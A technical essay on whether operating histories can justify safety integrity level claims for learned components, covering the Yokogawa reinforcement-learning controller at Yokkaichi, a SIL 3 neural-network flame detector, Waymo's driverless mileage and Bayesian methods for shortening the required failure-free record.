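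A conventional instrument may be the better guard against a condition that engineers can name. A visibility meter, for example, measures fog directly and independently of the camera's network, so the two are unlikely to fail at the same time. The plant can then rely on the camera only above a stated visibility and use other protection below it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted a similar statement of limits for every mission-critical device. No such instrument exists for a feature nobody has identified, so the plant would still need some test fires in the new surroundings.

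## Have any learned systems in service built a record that would count?

Learned systems have run for years in chemical plants and on public roads, but the best-known records would not support a SIL claim on their own. One chemical plant has used a learned controller for more than four years, but only for ordinary control. Waymo's driverless cars have far more operating experience, but it is spread across many software versions. At least one learned component does have a SIL-rated safety function. It is an industrial flame detector that contains a neural network and is certified to IEC 61508 for use up to SIL 3. The certificate's reliability figure is a prediction about the hardware, not a count of fires detected and missed.

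### Four years on a distillation column

In January 2022, a learned controller supplied by the automation company Yokogawa took over two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and belonged to the chemical company JSR, whose rubber business became ENEOS Materials that April. Conventional control had never been able to handle these valves. Operators had adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

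Yokogawa trained the controller on a simulator of the plant using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself according to a score. Engineers then compared the controller's decisions with past and live data, and for six months operators reviewed its suggestions and entered the ones they accepted.

The first autonomous run lasted 35 days (840 hours), and Yokogawa (2022) reported that all the product met its specification. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) observed no problems during the tests, although outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that the system had operated for more than four years without problems related to the model.

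Four years of continuous running is about 35,000 hours. If this were a safety function with no failures, the record would put an upper bound of about one per 11,700 hours on the dangerous failure rate, at 95% confidence. SIL 1 allows at most one per 100,000 hours, and a single column would need about 34 failure-free years to show that.

But the controller has no safety function. Rule-based limits restrict what it can do, the plant's alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch back to conventional control. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". IEC 61511's reason for counting non-safety experience does not apply, because trimming two valves to save steam is a different job from shutting down a column. These hours would therefore provide little evidence about a learned shutdown function.

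The safeguards also make the record harder to interpret. If a limit blocked a bad valve movement, the product would still have been good and the plant might not have counted a failure. An assessor would need to know how often the limits, interlocks and operators intervened. During the first run, nervous operators phoned a member of the plant's staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The calls do not show that anything was wrong, but a proper record would list each one with its cause.

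Yokogawa's accounts of the versions also seem to conflict. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was changed during a maintenance shutdown. *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new version with higher stability started work in April 2022, after such a shutdown, and that staff were building another. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, or the old model may still have been usable when the engineers replaced it. Either way, the 840 hours were run on an earlier version than most of the four years.

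This record is better in one respect than any a flame camera could build, because poor control shows up within hours in the liquid level and the quality of the butadiene, so a serious failure is unlikely to go unnoticed. The checking was less independent, because JSR evaluated safety and validity, and Yokogawa, which built the system, sponsored the Control Global article.

Hours at other plants cannot easily add to this record, either. Aramco has installed controllers based on the same algorithm as the Yokkaichi controller at its Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, and Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary savings of 10–15% in steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs acid gas. Yokogawa trained those controllers on a simulator of a different process, so their parameters differ from the Yokkaichi controller's and their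 hours belong in a separate record.

### A flame detector with a SIL 3 certificate

The flame camera in earlier sections is hypothetical, but a simpler flame detector has been on the market for years. The FL4000H, made by General Monitors, now part of the safety-equipment company MSA, measures infrared radiation instead of taking pictures. According to General Monitors' *FL4000H Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detector* (2024), a neural network classifies the signals as flame or non-flame, and the detector outputs that decision. The network is therefore part of the safety function.

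FM Approvals' *Certificate of Compliance to IEC 61508* (2024) declares the detector fit for SIL 1 to SIL 3 where demands are rare. FM Approvals, an American certification body, first issued it in 2009, and the current version lists compliance with parts 1, 2 and 3 of the 2010 edition, including the software requirements. FM Approvals evidently did not share Lundteigen's view that this edition rules out AI. The certificate does not describe how the assessors judged the detector's training.

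The network's small size may have helped. Shubinsky, Baliga and colleagues (2006) describe an example of the design in a patent application for General Monitors. Four sensors each measure a narrow band of infrared, and a mathematical transform turns each signal into 512 numbers. These numbers go to a hidden layer of four to eight artificial neurons, then to outputs for "flame", "false alarm" and "quiet". The detector can require the flame output to pass a threshold four times within a second before it raises the alarm. Such a network has at most about 16,000 parameters, whereas networks that interpret photographs commonly have millions.

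The example network learned from about a hundred recordings of 30 seconds each. Only 14 contained a flame, which came from a butane lighter, a propane torch or a pan of burning n-heptane. The rest included arc welding, torches, hand-waving, vibration and a hot oven. Shubinsky and colleagues state that this training was enough to detect methane, petrol and all other flames, but they give no detection rates. They also put the radiation typical of hydrogen flames at 2.9 microns, which none of the example's four sensors covers. Engineers can see this likely gap in detection from the choice of sensors, without understanding the network.

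### What the certified figure leaves out

The certificate gives the FL4000H a PFD of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, far below the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻³. A plant would need to detect about 125,000 fires in a row to demonstrate that PFD from operation at 95% confidence. The maker, General Monitors, did not try to do this, and its *Safety Manual FL4000H and FL4000 Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detectors* (2009) describes the reliability assessment as a "failure rate prediction" for an average temperature of 40°C.

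The number can be reproduced from the hardware alone. The certificate lists 1.28 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour that the detector's self-tests do not find, and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ that they do. It assumes that the plant tests the detector every 90 days and repairs a known fault within four hours. An undetected fault therefore lasts for 45 days on average, or 1,080 hours:

1.28 × 10⁻⁸ × 1,080 + 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 4 ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁵

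The sum has no term for cases where a working detector's network mistakes a fire for sunlight. This is normal practice under IEC 61508, which leaves systematic faults out of the calculated PFD. But the certified figure therefore does not include how often the network misses a fire, which an operating record would have to show. Braband and Schäbe's proposal to reserve part of the allowance for the model's errors would add the missing term.

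### How the makers could build a record

Killeen, a product manager at MSA, writes in *Minimising false alarms in flame detectors* that the company has used neural networks in flame detection since 2005 and that users have reported significantly fewer false alarms. These reports are useful evidence about false alarms, but not about missed fires.

The FL4000H logs the time, date and type of each event. Plants could compare these logs with their own fire reports, pool the results and count both detections and misses. About 3,000 independent fires without a miss would support SIL 3, if the detectors had the same parameters and settings. The sensitivity setting (low, medium or high) would also belong in the record, since the safety manual includes an instruction to confirm after a loss of power that it has not changed.

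A plant would also have to record which parameters each unit carried. According to the patent application, the maker loads standard parameters onto every unit of a model, as a frozen component requires, but users can update them over a data link, and a central controller can reprogram a whole group of detectors. The successor model, the FL5000, uses three neural networks, according to Envirotech Online's *The first high-performance flame detector is first in the industry with Bluetooth®*, so it would have to start its own record.

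Routine testing supplies less of the missing evidence than one might expect. Technicians check flame detectors with a test lamp, which can reveal hardware that has failed silently. In FM Approvals' *Honeywell Model FS7-2173*, a notice about another company's product, Honeywell reports that a few detectors in the field would not respond to a fire and that some gave no fault signal. It traced the problem to a failed optical sensor and a self-test that was not sensitive enough, and asked users to test every unit with the lamp and report whether it passed.

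Testing a learned flame detector with a lamp can miss the most important faults. In the design that Shubinsky and colleagues describe, a switch puts the detector into a test mode in which the network uses a separate set of parameters, trained to recognise the lamp. The test checks that the optics and electronics work but doesn't check the parameters that recognise a flame, so passing it would not count as detecting a fire.

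MSA's gas-leak detectors raise the same problem of exposure. The Observer-i, made by Gassonic, detects the ultrasound of escaping gas. Its "classic" mode compares the sound level with a threshold, while its "enhanced" mode uses a neural network to separate leaks from background noise. The detector has IEC 61508 certification, and a product announcement on Thomasnet describes it as suitable for SIL 3 and mentions more than 4,000 installed units. That many units would accumulate 35 million hours a year, but the count covers everything Gassonic had installed, including older models without a network. Hours that an Observer-i ran in classic mode would also provide no evidence about the network.

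### Driverless trains without learned lookouts

Railways have run driverless metros since the early 1980s, but those lines mostly avoid the task a train detector has to perform. Fences, tunnels and platform doors keep people off the track, and conventional signalling keeps the trains apart. Decades of safe service are strong evidence that this combination is safe, but not that a neural network can recognise a person on an open line.

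The German research project safe.trAIn, which began in 2022 and includes Siemens, set out to show how a railway could prove the safety of AI in driverless regional trains on the open line. The project concerns assurance and testing methods, so its results can help build a safety case but do not amount to years of passenger service by one frozen detector. Trials of obstacle detection with a driver in the cab could supply some of that exposure, provided the railway counts the obstacles independently of the detector.

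Alstom staff said in September 2026 that railways had so far applied AI only to functions that are not safety-critical, which suggests that a SIL-rated record is still some way off.

### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of September 2025, it had reported 127 million miles without a human driver. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is about 5 million hours, or about 145 times the running time in Yokkaichi.

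The most detailed comparison covers 56.7 million of these miles, up to January 2025. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team at Waymo, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in similar vehicles. At junctions, injury-causing collisions with other vehicles were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those in which an airbag inflated were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

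The data are better than most operating records. American rules require companies to report such crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, and Kusano and colleagues took their crashes from those reports. The mileage came from Waymo itself. An injury or an inflated airbag is hard to overlook, so *r*, the fraction of failures that reaches the record, should be high for the events they counted. It is probably lower for near misses. Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion, because Waymo had driven less than half of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed.

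However, the record fails as an operating-history argument, which requires the component to stay the same. The cars drove those miles on many software versions, and Waymo issued at least four software recalls between February 2024 and December 2025. One followed a collision with a utility pole, another concerned collisions with gates and chains, and a third concerned cars that passed stopped school buses.

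The first of these recalls also shows that failures in a fleet can be linked rather than independent. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and the software in both cars misjudged the pickup's path in the same way.

### Why "safer than a human driver" is not a SIL

A SIL sets an absolute limit on the rate of dangerous failures, whereas Waymo's comparison gives the ratio of its crash rate to that of human drivers. Waymo's crash rate can be much lower than the human rate and still exceed every SIL limit.

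Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and a driverless car has 0.8. At 25 miles an hour, the driverless car would average one injury crash every 50,000 hours. If each crash counted as a dangerous failure, that rate would be twice the maximum SIL 1 allows. Replacing the human drivers would still prevent four out of five injury crashes, which is a very good reason to replace them.

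Crashes and dangerous failures are different events. If another driver runs into a Waymo car that did nothing wrong, this counts as a crash but not as a dangerous failure. A car that passes a stopped school bus, however, has failed dangerously even if no child is crossing. Converting one count into the other would require a ratio like the one Short had to estimate for railway signals.

The comparison also covers the whole car. Cameras, radar, laser sensors, maps, planning software and brakes all contribute, and one part can make up for another's error. A car could have a good crash record even if one of its networks often missed pedestrians, because the laser sensors detected them. Someone who installed that network in a train might still cite the car's record, even though the train lacked that protection.

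The human benchmark remains useful where a person now does the job, such as a train driver watching the track ahead, and it sets a standard the public can understand. It does not help much with a flame detector, which a plant installs because nobody watches the pump hall all the time.

The table compares the records with the main conditions of an operating-history argument.

| Record | Same component throughout? | Conditions covered | Exposure | Would failures be noticed? | SIL-rated function? |
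|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | No, at least two versions | One column, all seasons | More than four years, too short for SIL 1 | Mostly, but safeguards may hide some | No |
| FL4000H flame detector | Only if plants track its parameters | Many industries, results not pooled | On sale for years, but fires not counted | False alarms yes, missed fires often not | Yes, up to SIL 3 |
| Observer-i gas-leak detector | Only in enhanced mode with the same parameters | Results not pooled | 4,000 units include other models | False alarms yes, missed leaks often not | Yes, "SIL 3 suitable" |
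| Waymo | No, many versions | Several American cities | 127 million miles by September 2025 | Serious crashes yes, near misses less reliably | No |

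## What can a record that falls short still support?

A record too short for SIL 2 or SIL 3 may still be enough for SIL 1, or for a role in which a conventional safety function protects against the main risk. Engineers can extend the record through shadow operation, in which the component processes live inputs while another system makes the safety decision. They can also combine it with evidence from development and testing. Bayesian methods can quantify this combined evidence, and in a favourable case they reduce the number of fires needed for a SIL 2 claim from 299 to 83. The reduction depends on prior confidence that is hard to justify for a trained network.

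### Making a smaller claim

If the flame camera may use half of the PFD allowed at SIL 1, as Braband and Schäbe suggest for a model's errors, it has to detect 59 fires without a miss. A thousand pump halls would have that many fires in about three and a half months. A maker that updated the network every eight weeks would need about 1,900 halls to collect 59 fires for each version.

Protection at this level is still worth having. If a hall has a fire every five years and the PFD is 0.1, the protection fails to respond about once in 50 years. A plant whose risk assessment requires SIL 2 needs a further tenfold risk reduction from another safeguard, for example a heat detector that triggers the water spray independently.

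A smaller claim makes up for a short record but not an unrepresentative one. If all 59 fires were petrol fires, the plant should restrict the claim to petrol. The other requirements for prior use still apply.

Some uses may not need even SIL 1. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) consider a warning about an operator error whose risk is so low that nobody had addressed it before. A warning that often fails to appear could be better than none, so its target could be less demanding than any in IEC 61508. The developer would still have to show that faults had been removed as far as reasonably practicable. This reasoning assumes that operators stay as careful as they were without the warning.

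### Letting a conventional safety function carry the risk

A learned component needs little or no safety credit if a conventional function keeps the plant safe when the component is wrong. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards reprint) gives an example classification of AI by its role. The table applies the classification's levels to process plants.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
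|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety system | A network triggers the water spray |
| A2 | Works within the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A network checks whether a lens is dirty |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A network helps engineers design a trip |
| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller changes how often an interlock has to act |
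| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A separate network plans maintenance |

A second scale grades the technology by how well engineers can show that it has the properties safety requires. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the report appeared. There is therefore no accepted way to use a Class III network at levels A to C, but a plant can use one at level D if it keeps the network properly separated.

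The learned controller in Yokkaichi is close to level C, because a bad valve movement could trigger an interlock. If the controller caused no interlock trips in its first four years, the rate of such trips would be below 0.75 a year, at 95% confidence. If the interlock also had a PFD of 0.01, accidents that began with the controller would occur less often than about once in 130 years. An assessor would need the plant's trip log to make this argument. Four years without a trip would still be far too little to support a SIL 1 claim for the controller itself.

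The plant could install the flame camera alongside a conventional heat detector, with either device able to start the spray. The plant would take credit only for the heat detector. It would have to show that the camera could not block or delay the heat detector's signal, and that false alarms would not lead staff to switch the system off.

This arrangement depends on a conventional function that is good enough alone. A heat detector may be adequate in a pump hall, but no simple device reliably finds people on an open railway line. Limits on a learned controller's output can also be too tight. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that simple limits can make the learned component merely imitate the limiter, so that it adds no benefit.

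### Collecting real demands in shadow operation

A railway could install the train detector on ordinary trains with its brake output disconnected. The driver would remain responsible for watching the track, and engineers would compare the detector's output with what was there. A miss would do no harm, so the railway could find the detector's faults before anyone relied on it.

Suppose 100 trains run 16 hours a day and each meets an obstacle every 100 hours, so the fleet meets 16 obstacles a day. The SIL 1 limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours then allows one miss in 1,000 obstacles. Showing that the fleet meets this limit at 95% confidence takes 2,995 independent encounters without a miss, or about six months of operation. Showing the same for SIL 2 would take just over five years.

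With shadow operation, plants can begin collecting data on fires in pump halls before an assessor has approved the camera, while conventional equipment protects the halls. It doesn't make the fires more frequent, however.

The railway needs a reliable list of the obstacles. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes back-to-back testing, which compares two systems' outputs for the same inputs, and advises engineers to check carefully how independent the systems are. If the railway checked the detector against a second network trained on the same pictures, both might miss the same person, and the comparison would show no disagreement.

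The protecting system may also end a demand before the learned component has to respond. If a driver brakes for a person 400 metres ahead, the train is already slowing for the rest of the encounter, and engineers may never learn whether the detector would have reacted in time at full speed. They should set a deadline for each detection in advance and count unclear cases separately, because treating them all as successes would exaggerate the evidence.

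Connecting the component can change the inputs it receives. A learned controller's valve movements affect the temperatures it reads next, so its shadow record may contain few of the plant states that its own control would produce. A flame camera is much less affected, because its decision does not change the picture until the spray starts. The train detector is in between. Drivers slow down in fog, for instance, so the shadow record would not show how the detector performs in fog if the railway removed the driver and let trains run faster.

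### Combining field data with test results

Kläs and colleagues point out that many safety arguments for AI use a number only for test results and treat everything else qualitatively. Their method adds the chance that the component will meet conditions outside those for which its developer intended it:

P(dangerous failure) ≤ *p*ₜ(1 − *s*) + *s*

Here *p*ₜ is the upper limit from testing on the failure probability, and *s* is the share of demands outside the intended conditions. The formula assumes that the component fails on all of those demands.

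One example is a network that recognises stop signs in Germany and may miss at most one in 500. In a test on 100,000 pictures of stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149 to show with 99.99% confidence that it meets that target. But some signs may fall outside the intended conditions, because the driver crosses into France or the sign gets a new design. If that happens with one sign in 2,000, testing has to show a miss rate of at most about 0.0015 instead of 0.002.

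Suppose the maker has tested the flame camera on every fuel except hydrogen, and one fire in 200 is a hydrogen fire. Counting all hydrogen fires as misses uses up half of the SIL 2 allowance of 0.01. To show that it stays within the other half, the camera must detect 595 fires of the tested kinds without a miss, instead of 299.

Even a record that gives no information about detection can help estimate how often untested conditions occur. For example, a plant's fire reports from years before it installed a camera may show which fuels burned. If none of 1,000 representative reports involved an untested fuel, the share of such fires is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. Kläs and colleagues expect that engineers will usually also need expert judgement, since future conditions may differ from past ones.

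A missed stop sign also does not count as a dangerous failure in their method if the component warns that its answer may be wrong. For the camera, the warning would have to lead to action in time, since a message asking someone to inspect the hall after an hour would do little against a petrol fire.

### How prior confidence can shorten the record

Bayesian inference starts with an assessor's beliefs about a component and updates them as evidence arrives. An ordinary calculation needs a complete probability distribution for the PFD, which few assessors could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood and colleagues used for replaced systems, needs only part of that distribution. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) presents an early version, which starts from the idea that some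 doubt about any safety claim is inevitable.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives examples of two kinds of partial belief. An assessor might be 80% confident that a robot will have no catastrophic failure in a certain state, or 90% confident that the probability of such a failure is below 0.001. Only the second kind of belief is plausible for a network that recognises flames.

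Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the camera's PFD is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most a less demanding target *p*. The calculation has four steps:

1. The assessor states θ and ε and makes no other assumption about the PFD.
2. If the belief is right, the worst case is a PFD of exactly ε, because better cameras are more likely to produce a clean record. If the belief is wrong, the worst case is a PFD just above *p*, because such a camera fails the target but still has the best chance of passing the test.
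3. After *n* independent fires, the first camera has a chance of (1 − ε)ⁿ of having detected them all, and the second has a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
4. Bayes' theorem weights these chances by θ and 1 − θ.

The confidence that the PFD is at most *p* is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.9, ε = 0.001 and *p* = 0.01, the better camera has a 92% chance of detecting 83 fires in a row and the worse one has a 43% chance. After 83 detections in a row, the probability of having the better camera is therefore 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.043), or 95%. The table shows how many fires are needed for other beliefs.

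| Belief before the first fire | Fires without a miss for 95% confidence in a PFD of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 90% confident that the PFD is at most 0.001 | 83 |
| 80% confident that the PFD is at most 0.001 | 173 |
| 50% confident that the PFD is at most 0.001 | 326 |
| 90% confident that the PFD is at most 0.005 | 149 |
| 90% confident that the PFD is at most 0.01 | No number is enough |
| No prior belief (standard formula) | 299 |

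An assessor who is only 50% confident needs more fires than the standard formula requires, because the method puts the other 50% of the assessor's belief just above the target. In the standard formula, 95% confidence means that a camera at the limit would pass the test only 5% of the time, while in the Bayesian calculation, 95% is the assessor's degree of belief about this particular camera.

The fifth row shows that a belief that only repeats the target does not help. When ε equals *p*, the two worst-case cameras are practically the same, so no clean record can distinguish them. The assessor can do without most of the fires needed for SIL 2 only if the assessor is already fairly confident that the camera is about ten times better than SIL 2 requires.

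The same calculation applies to road vehicles. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, report that the required distance without a death falls from 275 million miles to 69 million if the assessor is 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target. Even with such a bold belief, the required distance is still very large.

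A missed fire reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. The assessor said only that the PFD was probably at most 0.001, which includes a PFD of zero. With a miss in the record, a PFD of zero becomes the worst case, because a camera that never fails could not have missed a fire. An assessor who expects some misses has to describe their beliefs in more detail from the start.

If the maker corrects the fault, keeping the failure and the earlier successes in the calculation and assuming that the fix changed nothing is more conservative than restarting the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright for this. For a retrained network, even that assumption may be too optimistic, because retraining can make the PFD worse.

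### What could justify 90% confidence in a network?

For conventional systems, Bishop and colleagues point to good development practice and extensive checking of the code as evidence. They add that how much confidence such evidence should create is a separate question. Early Space Shuttle software was expensively developed and verified, yet it had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), by the same three researchers, cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear accident as examples of how badly wrong an assessment before operation can be.

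For a network, a careful training process is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how often careful training produces a PFD below 0.001. A maker could try to estimate this from its earlier networks. If they are a fair guide to the next one, and every possible success rate is equally likely beforehand, eight in a row with a PFD below 0.001 would justify 90% confidence that the next will also have one. But establishing that the eight networks had PFDs that low would take about 3,000 fires each, or 24,000 in total, which is 120 years at 200 fires a year.

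Test fires are the most direct source of prior confidence. The maker would need 2,302 without a miss for 90% confidence that the PFD is at most 0.001. If those fires were representative, they would already support SIL 2, and the maker would need no record from pump halls. A smaller series helps little. A thousand detected test fires give about 63% confidence, and with that as a prior, the camera's record would still need to include 266 real fires.

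Earlier Bayesian work on road testing left open where the prior should come from. Dong and colleagues present their reliability model as a source, since it could provide a prior from test images and robustness measurements. However, their estimate for handwritten digits was far below the ordinary test error, and an assessor who adopted an estimate that far below it could be very confident and wrong.

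Experience from other settings can also help, with diminishing returns. In one example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has completed 200 scenarios in a new setting without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence only from 84% to 90%, where it levels off.

Even when 90% confidence in a claim is justified, the remaining 10% can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of being 90% confident that the probability of an accident is one in ten million per mission. If the other 10% corresponds to a probability of one in 100, the average is about one in 1,000, or 10,000 times the claimed probability. He recommends looking for a "backup claim" that would hold even if the main one were wrong. If separate evidence showed that the probability was at most one in 10,000, the average would fall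 to about one in 100,000.

For the flame camera, successful tests on a simple set of fires could provide such a backup claim. Confidence of 90% that the PFD is below 0.001 would be hard to defend for a new network that interprets pictures. That confidence is more plausible for a very small network with a few infrared sensors and thousands of varied test fires, but then most of the work has gone into the tests.

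### Building confidence through early operation

An assessor can also make a claim about a limited period instead of a component's whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this idea for aircraft. Flight tests might cover only about 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may complete 100 million or more. The tests cannot support a prediction that far ahead, but they may support one for the small number of aircraft that fly in the first six months. Those flights then become evidence for the next six months.

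Bishop and colleagues turned this into a method for managing the growth of a fleet. They assume the assessor has some confidence that the vehicles have no relevant design fault, and again take the worst case for everything else. They calculate how much future operation will probably pass without an accident or other mishap. With 92% prior confidence and a mishap-free record, the assessor can be 95% confident that five times as much further operation will also be free of mishaps. After two mishap-free months of a trial with a fixed number of vehicles, the assessor could therefore be 95% confident of no mishaps in the remaining ten months of the year.

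A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. In one example, five vehicles accumulate 120 vehicle-months in 24 months. That supports another 600 vehicle-months, which would last those five vehicles ten years. If the operator then adds ten vehicles a month, the same allowance covers only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that extends the shortest period covered to 15.4 months.

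*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) includes this staged approach in its review of conservative Bayesian methods. The approach works best for a few machines doing a well-understood job in a controlled place, and Bishop and colleagues give the examples of an autonomous crane, a truck in an open-pit mine and a self-driving metro train. The approach assumes that neither the machine nor its use changes, and a single mishap destroys the confidence gained so far.

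A prior belief that the system is faultless is not credible for most trained networks. Bishop and colleagues suggest applying it to a simple safety monitor that brakes for a fixed obstacle, or replacing it with a belief in a very low failure probability. The second option works only over periods short enough for the total risk of failure to remain negligible. If the flame camera's PFD may be as high as 0.001, ten more fires add a risk of up to about 1%, but 100 fires add up to almost 10%. An assessor could use the approach for a first trial in a few dozen halls, but would then need better evidence to continue.

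A serious objection is that the first users carry the greatest risk. The earlier example assumed 90% confidence in a PFD of at most 0.001. As with a replaced version, the remaining 10% doubt means that the camera's average PFD before the first fire could be as high as 0.10. After 83 detected fires, the worst possible average is about 0.0015. A worker in one of the first halls may therefore depend on a camera with an average PFD almost 70 times the limit for later halls.

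Staged introduction reduces the total harm if the camera turns out to be bad, because fewer people are exposed before anybody finds out, but it concentrates the risk on those few. Participants in a trial may have agreed to the risk after it was explained to them, but people who cross a railway line have not. A railway should therefore keep the driver or other protection during the first stage, which makes that stage shadow operation. The same objection applies, though less strongly, when the railway first relies on the detector.

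### Field evidence in ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

Most of the field evidence discussed in ISO/IEC TR 5469 comes after approval. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a system's own incident statistics then provide ongoing evidence of its safety. Developers add reported incidents to the test scenarios, check whether performance still meets its targets, and consider intervening if the assumptions behind the safety argument no longer hold.

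For core functions that nobody can prove correct, the text allows developers to derive an acceptable failure rate from the target for the whole system and support it with evidence. It also recommends that test data include more of the rare events that would do great harm. This is sensible for finding faults, but engineers must weight the results by how often each event occurs in operation before using them to estimate the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

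An annex reviews how the techniques in IEC 61508-3 apply to AI. It accepts "increased confidence from use" as a measure to consider for development tools and translators, such as compilers. Millions of people may use the same version of a compiler, and wrong results often become visible. This makes evidence from use stronger for a compiler than for the flame camera, although a network compiler used for unusual designs may have little relevant history.

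TR 5469 only offers guidance, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will be a technical specification, which can set requirements. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the work is needed because existing general safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. Part 1 will contain requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional functions that protect systems using AI, and for AI as a development tool, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence - Functional safety and AI systems Part 1*, a German project entry. Engineers are to use it with existing safety standards. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

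### Main argument or supporting evidence?

People who would base the main argument on operating evidence start from how a component behaves, as IEC 61511 does for prior use and Schäbe and Braband do for conventional components. Their case is strongest when engineers can count the demands on the component and check whether it responded to each one, as in the tests for Sizewell B, because the results then reflect faults that no reviewer thought to look for.

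According to Bishop and colleagues, the British nuclear regulator asks for two "legs" of evidence: excellence in production and independent measures to build confidence, which include statistical testing. They consider this more realistic than civil aviation practice, where regulators check that developers followed good procedures and do not require statistics on design faults. The nuclear systems usually have moderate reliability targets and other layers of protection. The case for a trained network would rely more on the second leg, since the network's development provides less evidence for the first.

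Others would accept operating data only as supporting evidence, as EN 50129 does, or would rely mainly on analysis of the model, as Braband and Schäbe propose for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists operational data as one of seven families of evidence, which also include formal methods and expert judgement. Lee, Zhu and colleagues also warn that an external supplier may update a model outside the system owner's control, so the assessed version no longer exists. That objection is strong for a language model reached over the internet, but it does not apply to a flame camera whose parameters the plant can check and keep fixed.

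The two sides disagree mainly about whether a good operating record can make up for not understanding how a component works. A long record can show that a network rarely failed, but it can't identify which features of the surroundings that success depended on. Analysing the model could help identify them, although current methods explain only parts of a large network's behaviour. An operating record is therefore a reasonable main argument for a SIL 1 claim about a frozen component, if independent observers counted the demands and the surroundings stay the same. For higher claims or a new site, the record should be one part of an argument that also includes tests under the new conditions and a conventional safeguard.
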